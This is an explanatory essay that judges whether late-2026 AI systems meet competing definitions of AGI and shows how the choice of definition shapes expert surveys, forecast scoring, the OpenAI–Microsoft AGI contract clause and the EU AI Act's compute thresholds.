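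It is reasonable to conclude that no system has met the definition in OpenAI's charter yet. The charter is slightly harder to judge because it has no list of tasks, so someone could choose mostly short documents and argue that the models now outperform people. But the charter refers to work, which usually includes finding out what a client wants, noticing mistakes and finishing the job. The best measured system failed on more than four in five whole freelance projects, and the newest systems still needed correction on Epoch's tasks.

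The systems of late 2026 come closer to the Competent level in Morris and colleagues' framework, partly because it leaves out physical work, but whether they reach it is unclear. The GDPval results make it plausible that the best models match the median skilled adult at written work, but Fable's failure to notice its own mistakes counts against it on the metacognitive tasks. The framework has no agreed list of tasks that would settle how much this failure matters.

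Only definitions that require generality without much performance have clearly been met. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared on that basis in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

The table gives a verdict for each of the main definitions.

| Definition | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI surveys: every task, better and more cheaply | Failures on most freelance projects; only simple robot tasks | Not met |
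| Müller and Bostrom: most professions, as well as a typical human | No system has shown that it can do most professions, many of which are physical | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | 16.1% of freelance projects (Fable 5, July 2026) | Not met |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | None of six models met Epoch's employee standard | Not met |
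| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Near parity with experts on short documents; weak at noticing its own errors | Cannot be judged |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, which is too old to settle the question | Cannot be judged |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in one harness; no comparable trial on ordinary jobs | Cannot be judged |
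| LeCun's architecture: separate modules, including a world model | Language models still produce text one token at a time | Not met |
| Global workspace | Partial resemblance in Claude Sonnet 4.5; no agreed requirement | Cannot be judged |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Strong results in games, code and proofs; prize-level achievements need expert judges | Cannot be judged |
| Mollick: most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | His own trials of Fable 5.2, which he called "almost" AGI | Not met |
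| Agüera y Arcas: generality, whatever the level of performance | Models can attempt almost anything that people ask in words | Met |

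## How the definition changes forecasts, contracts and laws

Someone who predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 was right by Agüera y Arcas's definition and wrong by the one in OpenAI's charter. The forecaster loses little from this ambiguity, but a company whose licence expires when AGI arrives could lose billions of dollars. If a law applied to "AGI", developers would have to guess whether it covered them.

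### One event, two dates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when machines would outperform people at everything, using two wordings that they gave to random subsets of respondents. The HLMI wording, which 1,714 people answered, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other wording, which 774 people answered, is about "full automation of labor", which is reached once people could build machines that do every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Both wordings are about when this becomes feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.

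In the combined answers, machines had an even chance of doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so neither date is the answer of a median respondent.

It is hard to see how both dates could be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year *y*, this means:

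P(all occupations by *y*) ≥ P(all tasks by *y*)

A group that gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 should therefore give full automation of labour at least a 50 per cent chance by then. HLMI covers every task, including decisions that might not seem like separate tasks, such as when a surgeon should stop operating and call a colleague. But respondents may have read "task" as something short and self-contained, in which case their 2047 forecast is for something less than the definition describes.

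Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap arose because more optimistic people answered one of the questions. But Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, and they point out that the questions differed in more than wording. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who were asked about all occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. The survey therefore shows the effect of the whole set of questions, not just of replacing "task" with "occupation".

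The gap also appeared in the two earlier surveys that used these questions.

| Survey | Even odds of every task | Even odds of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The choice of question also affects how much researchers seem to have changed their minds after the release of ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation (full automation) moved 48 years earlier. But measured from the year of each survey, both waits shortened by roughly a third, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

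Some differences between forecasts come from the form of the question rather than the definition. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name the years in which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for its probability by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put them 34 years away. This effect could therefore explain a difference of a decade or two between surveys, though it is much smaller than the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations.

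A later survey, answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026, estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. Its respondents had not seen any of the 2026 systems, so the forecast was already old when it appeared.

Forecasts with similar dates can also disagree, because they may define HLMI differently. In 2012 and 2013, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey put even odds of HLMI at around 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the 2023 survey's date of 2047. But Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, while the later survey covered every task, so the similar dates don't show that expert opinion hardly changed in a decade. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a similar warning about the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which altered many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

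### Current forecasts and what they require

The table sets several recent forecasts beside the event each one describes. It includes the 2023 date for full automation for comparison.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 |
| METR's model (2026) | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
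| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Survey of December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (June 2026) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
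| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (June 2026) | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Survey of 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

Forecasts tend to give later dates for harder requirements, but the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the requirements, because the forecasters are different people who answered at different times. Metaculus forecasters volunteer, whereas the institute recruits a panel of experts and compares them with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Only a survey that randomly assigns its respondents to different wordings comes close to isolating the effect of the wording.

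The dates also depend on different conditions. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that AGI would arrive before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. These figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), though medians from a panel don't combine exactly. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent some years later. The HLMI forecasts in the 2023 survey assume instead that nothing seriously disrupts science, so a forecaster who fears a major war could give the same date as a colleague who doesn't, yet think HLMI much less likely to happen.

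When meeting one threshold implies meeting another, a forecast for the second shouldn't be later than a forecast for the first. The AI Futures Project's automated coder has to do all coding, which is among the tasks that HLMI covers, so anyone who expects HLMI by 2042 should expect an automated coder by then too. But a forecaster could consistently expect either Metaculus's harder question or the institute's definition to be met first, because a system could assemble a model car and pass the other Metaculus tests while being a poor accountant, or do excellent accounting without being able to control a robot.

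### How a vague forecast escapes being wrong

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gave AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Their score would be (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it arrived by then and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it didn't.

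A forecaster who gave "AGI" a 90 per cent chance without defining it can choose a loose definition afterwards and claim a Brier score of 0.01. A sceptic who gave it a 10 per cent chance can claim the same score by choosing a stricter definition. Both appear to be excellent forecasters, and nobody learns which of them to trust next time. The most confident people gain most from this, whereas someone who said 50 per cent scores 0.25 whichever definition applies.

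To prevent this, forecasters have to agree on a definition, and on who will apply it, before they know the result. The institute's question about AGI before 2100 is settled by whether most of its panellists agree that AGI exists, so the answer may depend partly on who is on the panel. Metaculus's tests leave less to opinion, but perhaps nobody will ever run them on the right system. Either arrangement is better than letting forecasters decide whether their own forecasts came true.

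### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-documented attempt to tie money to a definition of AGI is the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* describes the contract from that year, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The contract defined AGI in the words of OpenAI's charter, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

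According to Aguilera Briones, public reporting indicates that OpenAI made the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI had also written the definition and stood to gain from meeting it. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that while the clause was in force, Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Each man's view favoured his own company, though both may have been sincere.

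A later, undisclosed agreement, made in 2023, reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on the agreement by The Information.

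Profit looks much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but how easy depends on the test's exact wording. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the test as a model actually breaking the $100 billion mark, which accountants could verify. If the test were instead the "ability to generate" that much, someone would have to forecast prices, costs and competition, and the companies could disagree about all three. Neither version is a very good measure of what a machine can do. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, while a machine that did everyone's job might earn little if rivals sold similar machines cheaply.

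In October 2025 the companies gave part of the decision to outsiders. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Several terms depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right to host its programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
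- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models developed after AGI.

This made a declaration less drastic, because Microsoft would keep access to the models. But the panel still needed a definition. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process had not changed, but they didn't repeat the definition. Outsiders therefore couldn't be sure whether the panel would assess work, profit or both.

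A great deal of money still depended on the panel's answer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts Microsoft's share at 20 per cent of what OpenAI earns from selling its products, so every $10 billion of sales meant $2 billion for Microsoft. A panel can reduce the influence of the companies' interests, but the definition didn't specify what share of work AI must be able to do or which tasks count. The panel's members would have had to decide both themselves, and the losing company could then have disputed their choices.

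The companies removed the dependence in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause is gone. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Aguilera Briones is more cautious because the published terms don't show whether the panel still has any function.

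Other industries have also moved away from triggers that people can dispute. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. The trigger in newer bonds tends to be a measurement such as the wind speed at a particular place, rather than the insurance industry's total losses or a government's declaration of an emergency. In takeovers of drug companies, extra payments often depend on whether the US regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

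An observable trigger can still miss the event people care about. A storm may destroy a town while the wind gauge 30 kilometres away records a mild day. The fixed dates in the new agreement have the same weakness. If OpenAI built a machine in 2028 that did most of the world's work, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products for another four years, although the licence was originally meant to cover only what came before AGI. The companies evidently preferred that risk to arguing about the definition. Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" five months later did not affect the revenue share. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel.

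### Why European law counts calculations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates powerful AI without using human level as a threshold. It applies to "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show significant generality and are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This resembles a definition by work, but it doesn't specify the tasks, the standard of comparison or the share of tasks a model must perform. A developer couldn't tell from the definition alone whether 50 tasks are a wide range.

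The European Commission therefore issued guidelines in July 2025 with a numerical indicator. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training exceeded that threshold, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

The Act also has stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can estimate the number with a standard approximation:

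calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. For each token, running the model takes about two calculations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations, which is just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the threshold.

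Lawmakers had practical reasons for choosing compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers have to plan it long before they can test the finished model. They can know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, so they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. A test of the model's abilities would come later, and the developer and the regulator might disagree about which test to use.

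But compute is only a proxy. Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of training, so a later model could be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Training compute also leaves out much of the effect of a harness. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same training.

The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider how many tasks it does without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. Those criteria combine work, learning and the harness. It seems better to use compute to decide which models to examine first, and abilities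 to decide the difficult cases, than to rely on either alone.

The stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the comparison is with other AI models, a model could face these duties even if it is worse than people at most jobs. This suits a law about danger, since a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous regardless of what other work it can do. A law about unemployment benefits would need a test based on what work machines were taking over.

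### Grading the definitions

These cases suggest that the same definition may be good enough for one use and unworkable for another. Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes a way to assess definitions for one use in particular, which is settling public claims that AGI has arrived. The framework grades each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: competent people could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
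- Generality: the definition requires breadth, and nobody can narrow the range of tasks after seeing the results.
- Autonomy: it states whether a system must set its own goals. Requiring autonomy and explicitly not requiring it are equally acceptable.
- Comparator: it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- Stability: the rule gives comparable results over time, and any changes apply only to future claims.

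The framework does not combine these into one score, because a total would hide why definitions differ. Aguilera Briones applies the framework to one example from each family of definitions.

| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparator | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on many tasks (a common popular claim) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
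| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

People who reject any shared definition offer no threshold to assess, so Aguilera Briones gives them a low grade for testability and no other grades.

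A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the result, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who can change the rule. It describes the definition without grading it, since a definition isn't wrong just because its author profits from it. For ARC-AGI, the audit records that the benchmark is public and its prizes are disclosed, but that its authors still control the design of the tasks. The audit also needs a date because these answers can change. Within seven years, the two companies behind the Microsoft clause twice changed who decided and what depended on the decision.

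Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that use AI but have little influence over how others define it. They may adopt a foreign threshold in their own laws and then have to accept whatever changes its creators make. Aguilera Briones, who acknowledges a professional interest in governments adopting the idea, proposes that these countries keep the ability to challenge a definition, certify systems themselves and refuse revisions, without having to write every standard.

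The framework's main example is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold if "many tasks" is enough and people accept the tasks chosen. It fails if a system must match the adult across a full set of mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues require. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so the example does not settle whether the systems of late 2026 qualify. It does show a common trick, which is to compare a system with a demanding standard, such as a well-educated adult, but only on conveniently chosen tasks.

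The grades are open to challenge. One person chose the criteria and examples and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones accepts that independent graders might disagree. The high testability grade for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition seems generous, because people applying it can choose their own tests and may reach different totals.

The partial grades for economic work also apply to the charter's wording, not to every definition based on economic work. The charter gets only a partial grade for its comparator, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would probably get a high one under the framework's rules because it names a percentile and a year.
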